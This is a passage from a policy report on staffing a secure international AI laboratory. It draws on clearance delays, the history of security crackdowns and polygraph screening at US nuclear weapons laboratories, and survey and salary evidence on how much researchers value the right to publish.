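If the laboratory hires 1,000 people a year and each waits 243 days for clearance, about 666 people (1,000 × 243/365) are waiting at any moment and could withdraw. This estimate assumes that nobody leaves the queue.

If waiting candidates leave at a constant yearly rate *h*, the share remaining after *T* years is exp(−*hT*). No survey or personnel record gives a value for *h*, so any number is an assumption. At *h* = 0.7, about half of the candidates would leave within a year, and about 63% would remain after 243 days (0.67 of a year). The laboratory would then need to make nearly 1,600 successful offers to end up with 1,000 researchers. For every 1,000 offers a year, about 530 people would be waiting at any time, compared with 666 if none left.

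The next table varies both numbers. It gives the share of candidates who remain.

| Length of wait | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.7 | *h* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 114 days | 94% | 80% | 65% |
| 243 days | 88% | 63% | 39% |
| 365 days | 82% | 50% | 25% |

The 114-day row shows the American government's former goal for the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases. *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's statement to Congress (Czyz, 2026), reports that the government missed this goal by 92 days in early 2025. With the middle value of *h*, meeting the goal would almost halve the number of recruits the laboratory loses.

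*h* might be low at a laboratory with a monopoly, since no rival could offer a waiting researcher frontier work. Good salaries during the wait would also lower it. But researchers could still choose finance, university work or a less restricted kind of AI. Those with the best alternatives would probably leave first, so losing 37% of the candidates could mean losing more than 37% of the talent.

The average wait also doesn't show which candidates leave. Suppose that half of the candidates have simple histories and wait 100 days, while the other half have lived abroad and wait 386 days. The average is still 243 days, but with *h* at 0.7, 83% of the first group would remain and only 48% of the second. The laboratory's staff would become less international even if adjudicators approved everyone.

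If the laboratory pays recruits while they wait for clearance, one who waits 243 days and then works for five years spends 12% of their paid time waiting. For one who leaves after two years of cleared work, the share is 25%. The laboratory would recover some of this cost if recruits could do useful work while they wait.

### Ways to shorten the wait, or use it

One remedy is to let people start before the investigation is complete. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of the workers the American government vets can begin on a preliminary determination, which relies on quick checks such as fingerprinting and a review of the applicant's form for obvious problems. *DCSA Processing Times*, an article on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, reports that these determinations took an average of 23 days in early 2026 for jobs the government classes as high-risk. With *h*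 at 0.7, the laboratory would lose only 4% of its candidates if that were the whole wait.

The 80% is less encouraging than it looks, because only about half of the agencies supplied data and the figure includes many ordinary jobs with no access to secrets. Permission to start work is also different from an interim clearance, which gives temporary access to secret information. The laboratory could grant interim clearances, but recruits would then see its techniques before it had finished the checks meant to catch a spy, and they would remember those techniques even if it later withdrew their access. Recruits with relatives or long careers abroad would also be the least likely to pass the quick checks for an interim clearance.

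New staff could more safely spend the wait on unclassified work, such as studying published methods, running experiments on openly available models or building software tools that contain no secrets. This would suit some safety researchers well, since much of their work doesn't require the newest model. People hired to improve that model would benefit less, because the colleagues and results they need would be inside the secure area. The laboratory would also need a second set of offices and computers outside that area.

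A priority queue could help if the laboratory stayed small. DCSA carries out around 2 million investigations a year, so moving 1,000 recruits to the front would hardly delay anyone else. But priority would not make a foreign landlord or police force answer faster. In its strategic plan, DCSA also says it will sort cases by risk and make virtual interviews the default. Sorting by risk could hurt some AI researchers. In early 2026, DCSA's adjudicators were working to quickly close cases with no unresolved issues, and the case of a researcher with family in several countries may have some.

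The quickest remedy is to accept a clearance the recruit already holds. Within the American defense department, a transfer takes no more than two days on average. Between agencies it can take weeks or months, partly because they interpret the standards differently, according to LawAI. Intelligence officials told NISPPAC that they were planning a system to share vetting records among their agencies, but it was still at an early stage. The NATO-style agreements described earlier would similarly let countries accept each other's clearances. They would do little for most AI researchers, who have never needed a clearance and would still have to go through a first investigation.

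LawAI's proposals address a different problem, how the American government can bring in outside AI specialists within days or weeks of an emergency. Its largest proposal is a national reserve corps whose members would obtain clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods. It also suggests contracts that keep cleared experts on call, more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and a shorter look-back period for drug use.

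The reserve corps is the most useful model for an international laboratory, because vetting starts before the person is needed. The laboratory could sponsor doctoral students a year before they graduate, or university researchers who might join later. It would have to vet more people than it hired, and some would object to being investigated for a job they might never take. Faster hiring would also help, since LawAI found that even the government's expedited procedures routinely take three to six months. If those months come before the investigation rather than alongside it, a recruit could wait more than a year.

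Vetting systems can become faster, though the improvement doesn't always last. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the American government, reported that the average time for a Top Secret case fell from 305 days in 2019 to 135 a year later. DCSA's calculation error began around then, so the real improvement may have been smaller. During 2025, the agency cut its unfinished investigations by 56%, to about 117,000, and its Top Secret investigations became 50 days faster in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*. But a backlog of finished files then built up, awaiting adjudication. By mid-2026, new requests from the military and other agencies and a growing number of security alerts had raised the number of unfinished investigations to 152,000.

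A new computer system has not yet solved the problem either. The defense department began developing it in 2016 and planned to finish in 2019. Czyz told Congress that the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new and old systems by 2024 and expected to spend $2.2 billion more by 2031.

### Clearing a whole laboratory at once

Vetting would be hardest when the laboratory is founded, because thousands of people might apply in the same month. Three thousand applications are few compared with 2 million investigations a year, but most of those investigations are not Top Secret cases. In February 2026, about 3,000 Top Secret cases for defense contractors were waiting for adjudication, so a founding group of 3,000 would roughly double that queue.

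The system that clears the Energy Department's contractors is smaller, so extra applicants might slow it more. The monthly counts in the NISPPAC minutes add up to about 9,300 decisions on new Top Secret clearances in 2025, or about 770 a month. At that rate, clearing 3,000 more people would take the whole system almost four months. If officials could spare only a tenth of their capacity, it would take more than three years. They can sometimes work much faster. They decided 1,323 cases in December 2025, up from 679 in November, but they may have been catching up after the autumn government shutdown. An international laboratory could spread the work over several national services, although the smaller ones might have few trained investigators.

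An existing team that moves to the laboratory can resume its old work only when all the people it depends on have arrived. If each member of a team of ten has a one-in-ten chance of being among the slowest tenth of cases, which the old official averages excluded, the chance that the team includes at least one such case is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The founders could start with the members who clear first, but the missing person might be the one who understands the training code.

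Governments could avoid much of this founding delay by vetting likely staff during treaty negotiations, which would probably take longer than eight months. Cleared researchers might still have to wait for an approved place to work. Contractors told NISPPAC that approval of secure facilities takes 12 to 18 months because of a backlog at a single accrediting organization.

Once the laboratory was running, the delay would do less damage. Recruits who had applied eight months earlier would arrive at a steady rate, so the wait alone would not permanently reduce the number of staff. But some recruits would still withdraw while waiting, and the laboratory could not quickly hire someone with a skill it had not expected to need. Algorithms also improve so quickly that some of what a recruit knew when offered the job would be out of date by the time they started cleared work.

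Delays can also affect people who already have a clearance. The American government now checks records about them continuously instead of reinvestigating them every few years, and its systems produced more than 100,000 alerts in one quarter of 2025. During one quarter of 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for DCSA investigators rose from 9,000 to 27,000. An unresolved alert can stop a cleared employee from moving to a new program, and contractors complained to DCSA that they had no reliable timeline for resolving these cases.

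## What happened at weapons laboratories when security tightened

A researcher who has a clearance can still leave when the rules become stricter. The best record of how scientists react comes from the three American nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia, based in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. All three combine secret weapons work with ordinary science, and their security tightened suddenly from 1999 onward.

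### The Wen Ho Lee affair and the new rules

American officials suspected that China had obtained secret warhead designs, and investigators focused on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at Los Alamos. Lee had copied nuclear weapons data onto portable tapes. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *At labs, tighter security poses security threat*, prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets. After nine months in solitary confinement, he pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and the judge apologized for how the government had handled the case.

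The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, had a polygraph program that covered about 800 employees. Congress extended it to 13,000 in October 1999 and to about 20,000 the next year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The Energy Secretary could exempt people, but Congress barred exemptions based on "the need to maintain the scientific vitality of the laboratory", the American Institute of Physics reported.

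The department also tightened the rules for foreign visitors. The three laboratories had received about 6,400 of them in 1998, including 1,800 from countries the government considered sensitive, according to the National Academies report *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999). Intelligence services now had to check some visitors' names in advance. The department hoped to finish each check in ten days, but the checks were taking far longer.

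In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives with sensitive weapons information were missing. The drives turned up behind a photocopier in June. The FBI questioned employees, some of whom took out second mortgages to pay lawyers. The Energy Secretary asked two former members of Congress, Baker and Hamilton, to review the incident. *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation* (Baker and Hamilton, 2000) concluded that the threat of prosecution was making security worse. The department had a "zero tolerance" policy on security lapses, and employees who feared prison for a mistake would stop reporting mistakes.

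Some of the rules also directly slowed research. One employee described the new regime as "Zero infractions, zero tolerance, zero work, zero IQ." Baker and Hamilton found that some employees could not run the computer programs they needed because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks.

### Who stayed away and who left

A Los Alamos spokesman told the Christian Science Monitor that the number and quality of applicants had held up, but that more people were turning down offers. Asian and Asian American candidates had almost stopped accepting the most sought-after positions.

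*Why Science Can't Be Done in Isolation*, an essay by a Los Alamos scientist, reported a 60% drop in top researchers accepting postdoctoral fellowships. This was the writer's own count, given without the underlying numbers. Few people receive these fellowships, so a few refusals could produce a drop of that size. Activists had also urged scientists of Chinese descent to boycott the laboratories. In February 2000, Los Alamos reportedly received no applications from Chinese graduate students for its top fellowships. Previously, about half of the ten finalists had been ethnic Chinese.

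Laboratories lost some candidates before they could refuse an offer. The essay's author discouraged a promising young scientist in China from applying because Los Alamos would have monitored the newcomer's every move. In the Christian Science Monitor's *After spy charges, foreigners feel unwelcome at labs*, a Los Alamos physicist whose research was not secret said that one foreign colleague had left and a joint project with Russian scientists was on hold. The physicist had also withdrawn an offer to a postdoctoral candidate after almost a year of recruiting.

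Departures also rose in some groups. The figures below come from an article by Katie Hafner in HPCwire's *COMMERCIAL NEWS* (2000).

| Group | Share of staff leaving in a year |
|---|---|
| Leading government laboratories, traditionally | about 4% |
| Some Sandia computing groups, 2000 | 11% |
| Parts of Livermore, 2000 | 12% |
| Advanced Computing Laboratory at Los Alamos, 2000 | 41% (14 of 34 people, including some about to leave) |
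| Private industry, typical | about 25% |

These numbers are weaker evidence against tight security than they appear, because the worst losses were in computing at the height of the dot-com boom. A senior government scientist could then leave a $90,000 salary for one half as large again, plus stock options. NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, which is not a weapons laboratory, was also losing engineers to start-ups. Los Alamos's director, John Browne, said in Route Fifty's *Lab focuses on retaining staff* (2000) that the laboratory's overall rate of departures had not changed appreciably in five years. Browne had an obvious interest in saying so, but losing 14 people from one computing group would barely affect the rate at a laboratory with thousands of employees.

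Budgets explain some of the other changes. Fleck (2000) reported in *Labs Report Hires, Morale Plummeting* that Sandia hired fewer than 100 people in 2000, compared with over 400 the year before, and that its vice president blamed a shortage of money. Congress had also cut, from 6% to 4%, the share of their budgets that the laboratories could spend on research they chose themselves. *Scientists Leaving Ignition Facility* (2000) reported resignations at Livermore's laser project, where a laboratory representative blamed the budget rather than fear of security investigations.

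After nuclear testing ended in 1992, weapons scientists had to judge from computer models and laboratory experiments whether old warheads would still function. The operating organizations at the Nevada test site lost nearly half of their staff with test experience in about five years, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recruitment and Retention at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2002). That decline began before the Wen Ho Lee case became public.

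The drop in acceptances among Asian candidates is the best evidence that security itself, or the suspicion that came with it, kept people away, although nobody published full figures. Pay and budgets can't easily explain why Asian candidates in particular stopped accepting offers, since private companies were offering stock options to everyone.

Tighter security probably made people already at the laboratories less willing to accept lower pay than industry offered. Pete Beckman, a computer scientist who left Los Alamos for a software company in April 2000, told Hafner that earning 30% less than in industry had been acceptable while the job was fun. "But you can only put up with so much," he added. Four colleagues left for the same company at the same time. An AI laboratory would face a larger pay gap if it paid government salaries, so it would depend even more on researchers enjoying the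 work.

### Why a polygraph flags so many innocent people

Opposition from weapons scientists helped persuade Congress to ask for a scientific review of polygraph tests. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrated the problem with polygraph screening using an imaginary group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. An index of 0.90 means that if one random spy and one random innocent employee take the test, the spy gets the more suspicious result 90% of the time.

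The examiner also has to decide how suspicious a result must be before an employee fails. The National Research Council compared a strict threshold with a lenient one.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Innocent employees who fail | Spies among all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | about 1 in 200 |
| Lenient, to spare innocent employees | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | about 1 in 20 |

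With the strict threshold, 80% of spies fail, and so do 16% of innocent employees. But there are 999 innocent employees for every spy, so only 0.5% of those who fail are spies. If there were ten times as many spies, the figure would still be only about 5%. In general, if *p* is the share of employees who are spies, *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent employees who fail, the chance that someone who fails is a spy is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

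For an AI laboratory with 3,000 employees and three spies, the strict threshold would catch two or three spies and put about 480 innocent people under suspicion. The lenient threshold would flag about a dozen innocent people but would probably miss at least two spies.

Polygraph screening is likely to be less accurate than the research suggests, because most studies concern specific events, such as a theft, where the examiner can ask about something definite. An examiner screening for spies has to ask general questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed secret information to an unauthorized person. An honest scientist may not be sure whether a careless remark at a conference counts.

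Officials could investigate employees who fail a polygraph test rather than dismiss them all. But the National Research Council warned that this would take a great deal of time and money, and that the alternative was to stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees. Supporters of screening argue that it also deters spies and prompts confessions, and it can do both if employees believe the test works. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

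The National Research Council advised the government not to rely on polygraphs for screening, but the Energy Department took several years to follow the advice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, in October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen people unless it had a specific cause. No published study shows how many scientists left, or never applied, because of the tests.

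### The 2004 shutdown

On July 16, 2004, the director of Los Alamos suspended almost all work at the laboratory. Two secret computer disks had been reported missing, and a laser had partly blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. The Associated Press article *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reported that the laboratory might have discovered this quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet.

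Los Alamos managers divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and allowed each to restart only after a safety and security review. A few critical activities continued under special supervision. The dates come from GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005).

| Type of activity | Number | When almost all had restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as office work and unclassified computing | 341 | mid-August 2004 |
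| Moderate risk, such as light laboratory work | 25 | November 2004 |
| High risk, including work with nuclear materials or secret removable disks | 18 | February 2005 |

Nobody knows what the shutdown cost, because Los Alamos did not record how employees spent their time. The laboratory estimated $121 million, but left out most of the support staff who kept working on behalf of suspended projects. GAO calculated that including them would raise the estimate to about $155 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which supervises the laboratory, put the maximum at $370 million by counting a whole unit as idle until its last activity restarted. Los Alamos was spending roughly $2 billion a year, so the estimates range from about three weeks to two months of spending.

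Some of this money paid for safety improvements, and some scientists used the time to write papers or clear a backlog of less risky work. The weapons programs postponed several milestones but changed only one major delivery date, and managers told GAO that almost all programs had caught up by the autumn of 2005. A well-funded laboratory with long deadlines can evidently recover from a shutdown like this.

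An AI laboratory might find it harder to restart work after a shutdown. Most activities at Los Alamos restarted within a month because they involved little danger and no secret disks. If nearly every experiment at an AI laboratory used protected techniques, those experiments might all have to wait for the slowest kind of review. AI methods also change much faster than warheads, so some research plans would be outdated after a seven-month delay.

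### The laboratories kept hiring

The laboratories responded to the losses of 2000 by making their jobs more attractive. By 2002, Los Alamos and Livermore were offering signing bonuses, flexible hours and monthly stipends in fields with high turnover. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the laboratories had carried out the recruitment strategy the government wanted, though it was too early to tell whether it worked.

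In 2023, Los Alamos hired 2,500 people, a peak year, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). Some of that hiring was for the laboratory's new production of plutonium cores for warheads, so the number is only weak evidence about research talent. Keeping people was harder. James Peery, then director of Sandia, said that a disproportionate number of employees were leaving after three to seven years. Los Alamos's director complained about losing people just as they became proficient.

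High turnover may have causes other than employees' dislike of secrecy. FedManager's *NNSA Must Budget for More Staff* reports a GAO finding that turnover among NNSA's contractors had risen above the rate for the federal government overall. It mentions long delays in approving changes to pay and benefits. Pay was also a problem for recruitment in 2000, when Sandia negotiated with a candidate for two months and then could not come up with the $135,000 salary the candidate wanted.

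The strongest evidence that guarded laboratories can do excellent science comes from Livermore. In December 2022, researchers at the same laser project that had been losing staff in 2000 produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The work took much longer than planned, but few other places had the equipment to attempt it. An international AI laboratory with most of the world's best computers could also attract people who need equipment they can't find elsewhere.

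### Open work outside the fence

Many scientists at the weapons laboratories spend little or no time on classified work. In 1999, the National Academies estimated that perhaps 70–75% of the laboratories' work was unclassified. The laboratories separate classified from unclassified work with fences, guarded entrances, different badges and separate computer networks. Uncleared staff work in open buildings. Cleared staff can move between the open and classified areas, but must leave classified documents and data behind when they enter the open ones.

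A young scientist often arrives as a postdoctoral researcher on the open side, in a field such as materials or plasma physics. The scientist can publish and work with foreign colleagues while managers assess their ability. Those who want a permanent job in the weapons program can then apply for clearance, and they have useful work to do while they wait. Bill Press, deputy director of Los Alamos in 2000, called basic research "the hook" that brought people into the system, according to Fleck. Basic research received only 7.4% of the laboratory's budget, which Press considered highly inadequate.

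The 1999 committee thought a career entirely "behind the fence" would deter most of the leading researchers the laboratories needed. It recommended "high fences around narrow areas", meaning strict protection for real weapons secrets and much lighter rules elsewhere.

A second inquiry, the Commission on Science and Security, reached a similar conclusion after the crackdown. Led by John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, it published *Science and Security in the 21st Century* in 2002. It found that scientists and security officers no longer trusted each other, and that the Energy Department had no system for deciding which assets needed the most protection or how much a new rule would hinder research. Hamre complained in *Science and Security at Risk*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, that the department had applied its new measures even to laboratories that did no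 secret work.

The commission wanted each laboratory's director to be both chief scientist and chief security officer. According to AIP, the department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations. Combining the two roles is a useful idea for an AI laboratory, because a security chief who answers only for leaks has good reason to add rules when someone else must explain the lost research.

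The open side is also where most foreign scientists work, and Congress has been restricting it again. Since April 2025, American law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver. In June 2026, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to curb Chinese nationals' access to the national laboratories (IANS, *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny*, 2026). A bill in Congress would bar nationals of those four countries and Cuba from all American national laboratories, including those that do only open research (Kredo, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*, 2026).

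By contrast, the White House promised in its August 2026 science strategy to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields important to national security. Graham (2026) notes in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the previous year's National Security Strategy had described global talent as a threat to American workers. A foreign researcher considering an American laboratory would have to guess which policy will last.

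### Could an AI laboratory have an open side?

The National Academies committee believed openness and secrecy could coexist because they applied to different information. Spies mainly wanted detailed weapon designs and the know-how to build them, while scientists needed free discussion of subjects such as lasers, materials and computer science. The committee compared this to a microelectronics company that publishes research on materials but hides how it makes a particular chip.

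AI research is harder to divide in this way. A physicist can study how metals behave under pressure without learning how a warhead fits together, but a better way to train a small, public AI model may also work on the laboratory's largest one. The method would then become secret, possibly after the researcher had discussed it with many people in the building. Even a modest improvement in efficiency could be sensitive for a laboratory like MAGIC, which must stop outsiders from getting more out of limited computing power.

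Staff who moved between secret and open work could also leak secrets without meaning to. Suppose an uncleared colleague describes an experiment, and a cleared researcher says it isn't worth trying. If the cleared researcher knows this from secret results, the advice reveals something about those results. Weapons scientists have the same problem, but much of their open work is less closely related to warhead design than open AI research would be to an AI laboratory's secret work. An AI laboratory might have to forbid many ordinary conversations about research, or keep cleared and uncleared staff apart.

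Some work could stay open. Researchers could experiment on public models, as recruits could while they wait for clearance. They could also develop tests for dangerous abilities, or use a finished model for medical research through an interface that hides its weights and training methods. Engineers could work on cooling and power supplies. The laboratory could recruit through these projects, including people from countries whose citizens it would not clear, and judge candidates' work before sponsoring a clearance.

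This arrangement would suit the Intelsat plan, which mainly protects weights, better than MAGIC. MAGIC's open side would offer little to people who want to build the most advanced models, and even safety researchers would eventually need to check their findings on the newest ones. The longer the laboratory kept its methods secret, the more the two sides would differ, and newly cleared researchers might need months of retraining before they could contribute.

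## How much researchers value the right to publish

A researcher who moves to the secret side of a laboratory gives up most or all future publications. The number of researchers who would refuse, and the extra pay that would change their minds, depend on why they want to publish.

Some researchers want to publish because they enjoy taking part in open science. They want to be first to a result, hear what their peers think of it and see others build on it. Others need papers to prove their ability to future employers, who can't judge work they never see. Most researchers probably have both motives. A laboratory that bans publication could offer a secure, well-paid career to people who want papers for their CV, but it would find it harder to compensate people who want to take part in open science.

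In AI, publishing papers helps people get jobs. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses the records of ICLR, a leading AI conference that releases the submissions it rejects as well as those it accepts. It covers about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compares accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar careers and referee scores. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers.

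Five years after moving to the big companies, researchers' publication output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who took tenure-track university posts. They may have wanted papers mainly to get hired, or they may have missed publishing but found that the pay and the computers made up for it. Separating these explanations would require knowing what the same person could earn with and without the right to publish, which job moves alone don't show.

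### Biologists with several job offers

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999) uses a survey, conducted between June 1998 and June 1999, of biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. Most were at the end of a postdoctoral fellowship. Of the 107 who had received offers, 66 had at least two offers for research jobs, for a total of 166. For each offer, Stern asked about the starting salary, bonus, stock options and chances of promotion, and whether the biologist could publish in outside journals.

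A simple comparison of salaries at open and secretive employers would mislead, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose an open company offers a star biologist $75,000 and a secretive company offers an average biologist $60,000. Openness seems to go with higher pay, but if the secretive company would have offered the star $100,000, the star gives up $25,000 a year for the right to publish by choosing the open company. Stern removed this bias by comparing only offers made to the same person.

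Across all job offers, those that allowed publishing paid about 3% more, a difference well within the margin of error. But among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about a quarter less.

Stern's abstract describes this as a 25% discount for firms that allow publishing. To offset that discount, a secret employer would have to pay 33% more than an open one, because the increase is measured from the open company's $75,000 rather than from $100,000. Stern's introduction also describes the gap as a 25% premium at firms that forbid publishing, which equals a discount of only 20%.

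The original estimates are differences in the logarithm of salary. The table converts them into both kinds of percentage.

| Offers to the same person | Estimate | Discount at an open employer | Extra pay at a secret employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other adjustment | −0.27 | 24% | 31% |
| Adjusted for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 | 21% | 27% |
| Also adjusted for type of employer | −0.18 | 16% | 20% |
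| Same adjustments, non-academic offers only | −0.14 | 13% | 15% |

The last row is probably the most relevant to an AI laboratory, which would compete with companies more than with universities. It is also the least certain, since its margin of error includes zero.

All four rows rest on limited data. About 91% of the offers allowed publishing, so only around ten of those with usable answers forbade it. When Stern included several freedoms in one calculation, the effect of permission to publish shrank to −0.06 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while permission to continue one's own research had an effect of −0.17. Employers that allow one freedom often allow the other, and the sample is too small to separate their effects. The biologists may have been accepting lower pay for control over their work in general. A laboratory that banned publication and also assigned its researchers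 to projects would take away both freedoms.

The pay gap could also understate how much scientists like to publish. In Stern's model, an open employer also benefits, because staff who take part in open science hear about discoveries early, and some of that benefit may go into their salaries. The difference in pay between an open and a secret job is then *γ*(*φβ* − *α*), where *γ* is the scientist's ability, *α* the value the scientist places on open science, *β* the benefit to the employer and *φ* the share of that benefit the scientist receives. A negative difference means that *α* is larger than *φβ*. If *φβ* is above zero, the scientist's own valuation is larger than the gap, and a secret employer would have to pay the full *α* to be equally attractive.

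When *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* appeared in *Management Science* in 2004, its abstract no longer gave the 25% figure. Williams (2015), *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the published estimate after further adjustments as −0.19 and describes it as a discount of about 20%. An exact conversion gives a 17% discount, or 21% extra pay at a secret employer. The 33% figure is therefore near the top of the plausible range, and 15% to 25% fits the adjusted figures better. Williams also points out that the study does not rule out career concerns. The biologists may have accepted lower pay because papers would earn them more later.

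It is also unclear how to apply these percentages to AI salaries. The average offer in Stern's sample was about $62,000, so 20% extra was about $12,000 a year. In Stern's model, the pleasure of publishing is worth a sum of money that grows with ability, not a fixed share of salary. An AI researcher who earns $1 million might want $200,000 more to give up publishing, or only a few tens of thousands.

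### Scientists who would give it up for nothing

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for jobs. They used a method they had described in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier paper on 1,400 junior life scientists. Each respondent gave the lowest salary they would accept for each of a set of industry research jobs that differed only in how much publishing the company allowed. Someone who would take a job that allows publishing for $90,000 and one that doesn't for $108,000 values publishing at $18,000, or 20% of the lower salary. Because the method measures this value for each person, it can reveal large differences that an average would hide.

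Some candidates would not give up publishing for virtually any amount of money. But more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay, and the earlier paper found that some scientists considered publishing a burden. The respondents were answering hypothetical offers, so they had nothing at stake. Stern's biologists had real offers, but the sample was small, whereas the larger survey shows the full range of pay that candidates would want in exchange for giving up publishing.

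According to *The Price of Silence*, scientists who valued papers mainly for helping them get jobs asked for less extra pay to give up the right to publish than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This is what one would expect if money can make up for a weaker CV but not for a lost contribution to science. In the 2014 survey, people who cared more about recognition from peers or about contributing to society also asked for more, while those who cared more about money asked for less.

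A secret laboratory could save money by hiring people who don't mind secrecy. Many such people already prefer industry. Roach and Sauermann (2010) found in *A taste for science?* that doctoral students who wanted industrial jobs had a weaker taste for science and cared more about salary and access to resources than those who wanted academic careers. An AI laboratory with most of the world's best computers would appeal strongly to that group.

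However, candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those from top institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay wherever they worked. Sauermann and Roach (2011) conclude in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* that employers who allow publishing do not get such people cheaply, and employers who forbid it have to pay them even more. A laboratory that hired only those willing to give up publishing without extra pay would lose some of its best candidates.

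The pay premium a laboratory must offer depends on what share of the candidates it needs. Suppose 30% of candidates would accept a publication ban without extra pay, 40% would want 20% more, and 30% would refuse at any salary. These shares are invented, but the survey found people of all three kinds. A laboratory that needs a quarter of the candidates pays no premium. One that needs half of them has to pay 20% more, and if it uses a single salary scale, the extra also goes to people who would have come without it. One that needs four-fifths can't fill all its posts.

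### What surveys have asked machine learning researchers

Nobody seems to have asked AI researchers the same question about salaries. In the newest large survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) asked 2,385 reviewers, authors and other participants how open peer review should be. Over 80% wanted conferences to release the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% supported releasing rejected manuscripts. These answers concern how conferences should treat submitted papers, so they don't show how researchers would react if an employer stopped them from submitting any.

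*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an older survey, comes closer to measuring how much researchers value publishing. It asked machine learning researchers whether institutions should practice pre-publication review, which means considering possible harms before releasing research. Of the 373 who answered, 59% agreed and 33% disagreed. The survey also asked how strongly researchers were obliged to share different parts of their work. For a detailed description of methods, the average answer lay between needing "a very strong reason not to share" and having to share every time.

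Together the answers suggest that many researchers would tolerate a review that delays a few dangerous papers but would object to a general rule that methods be kept secret. MAGIC's rules would be much closer to the general rule. But the respondents said what institutions and colleagues ought to do, and people often work for employers whose policies they dislike. They also answered before frontier companies became as secretive as they are now.

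### DeepMind's publication rules

Universities let their staff publish almost anything, and they are losing AI researchers to companies that don't. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported that corporate researchers with doctorates can earn up to five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000. According to Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026), a study of 42,000 AI researchers found that the top 1% of industry scientists who publish earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics. A premium of 33% is small next to these differences. Many researchers evidently accept less publishing when the pay is high enough, although companies also offer them better computers.

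Google DeepMind is a more direct test, because it changed its rules for people who already worked there. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 AI researchers and engineers through public information. DeepMind hired about 12 of them for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only two for each one who left by the third quarter of 2026.

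Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But the more open companies did not do better, as they should have if secrecy were the main reason. The table combines Zeki's ratios with what is publicly known about each company's practice.

| Company | What staff may publish | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Many papers, but with tougher review and some six-month delays since 2025 | 12 in 2023, 2 in 2026 |
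| Meta | For many years, most research and the weights of its main models | 3 in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Selected research; its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Much safety research; it said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable | 22 in 2025 |

Anthropic had the highest ratio and was also the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Over twelve months, 25% of them went there, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Few of the researchers who joined Anthropic or OpenAI to work on language models can have expected to publish more about how those models were trained. Some of the other 40% may have been looking for more openness.

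The ratios of hires to departures also exaggerate the differences in how staff feel. Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers and lose ten a year. If one doubles in size, it has to hire 110 people and its ratio is 11, while if the other grows by a tenth, it hires 20 and its ratio is 2, even though staff are equally likely to leave either one. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind, so growth accounts for much of Anthropic's advantage.

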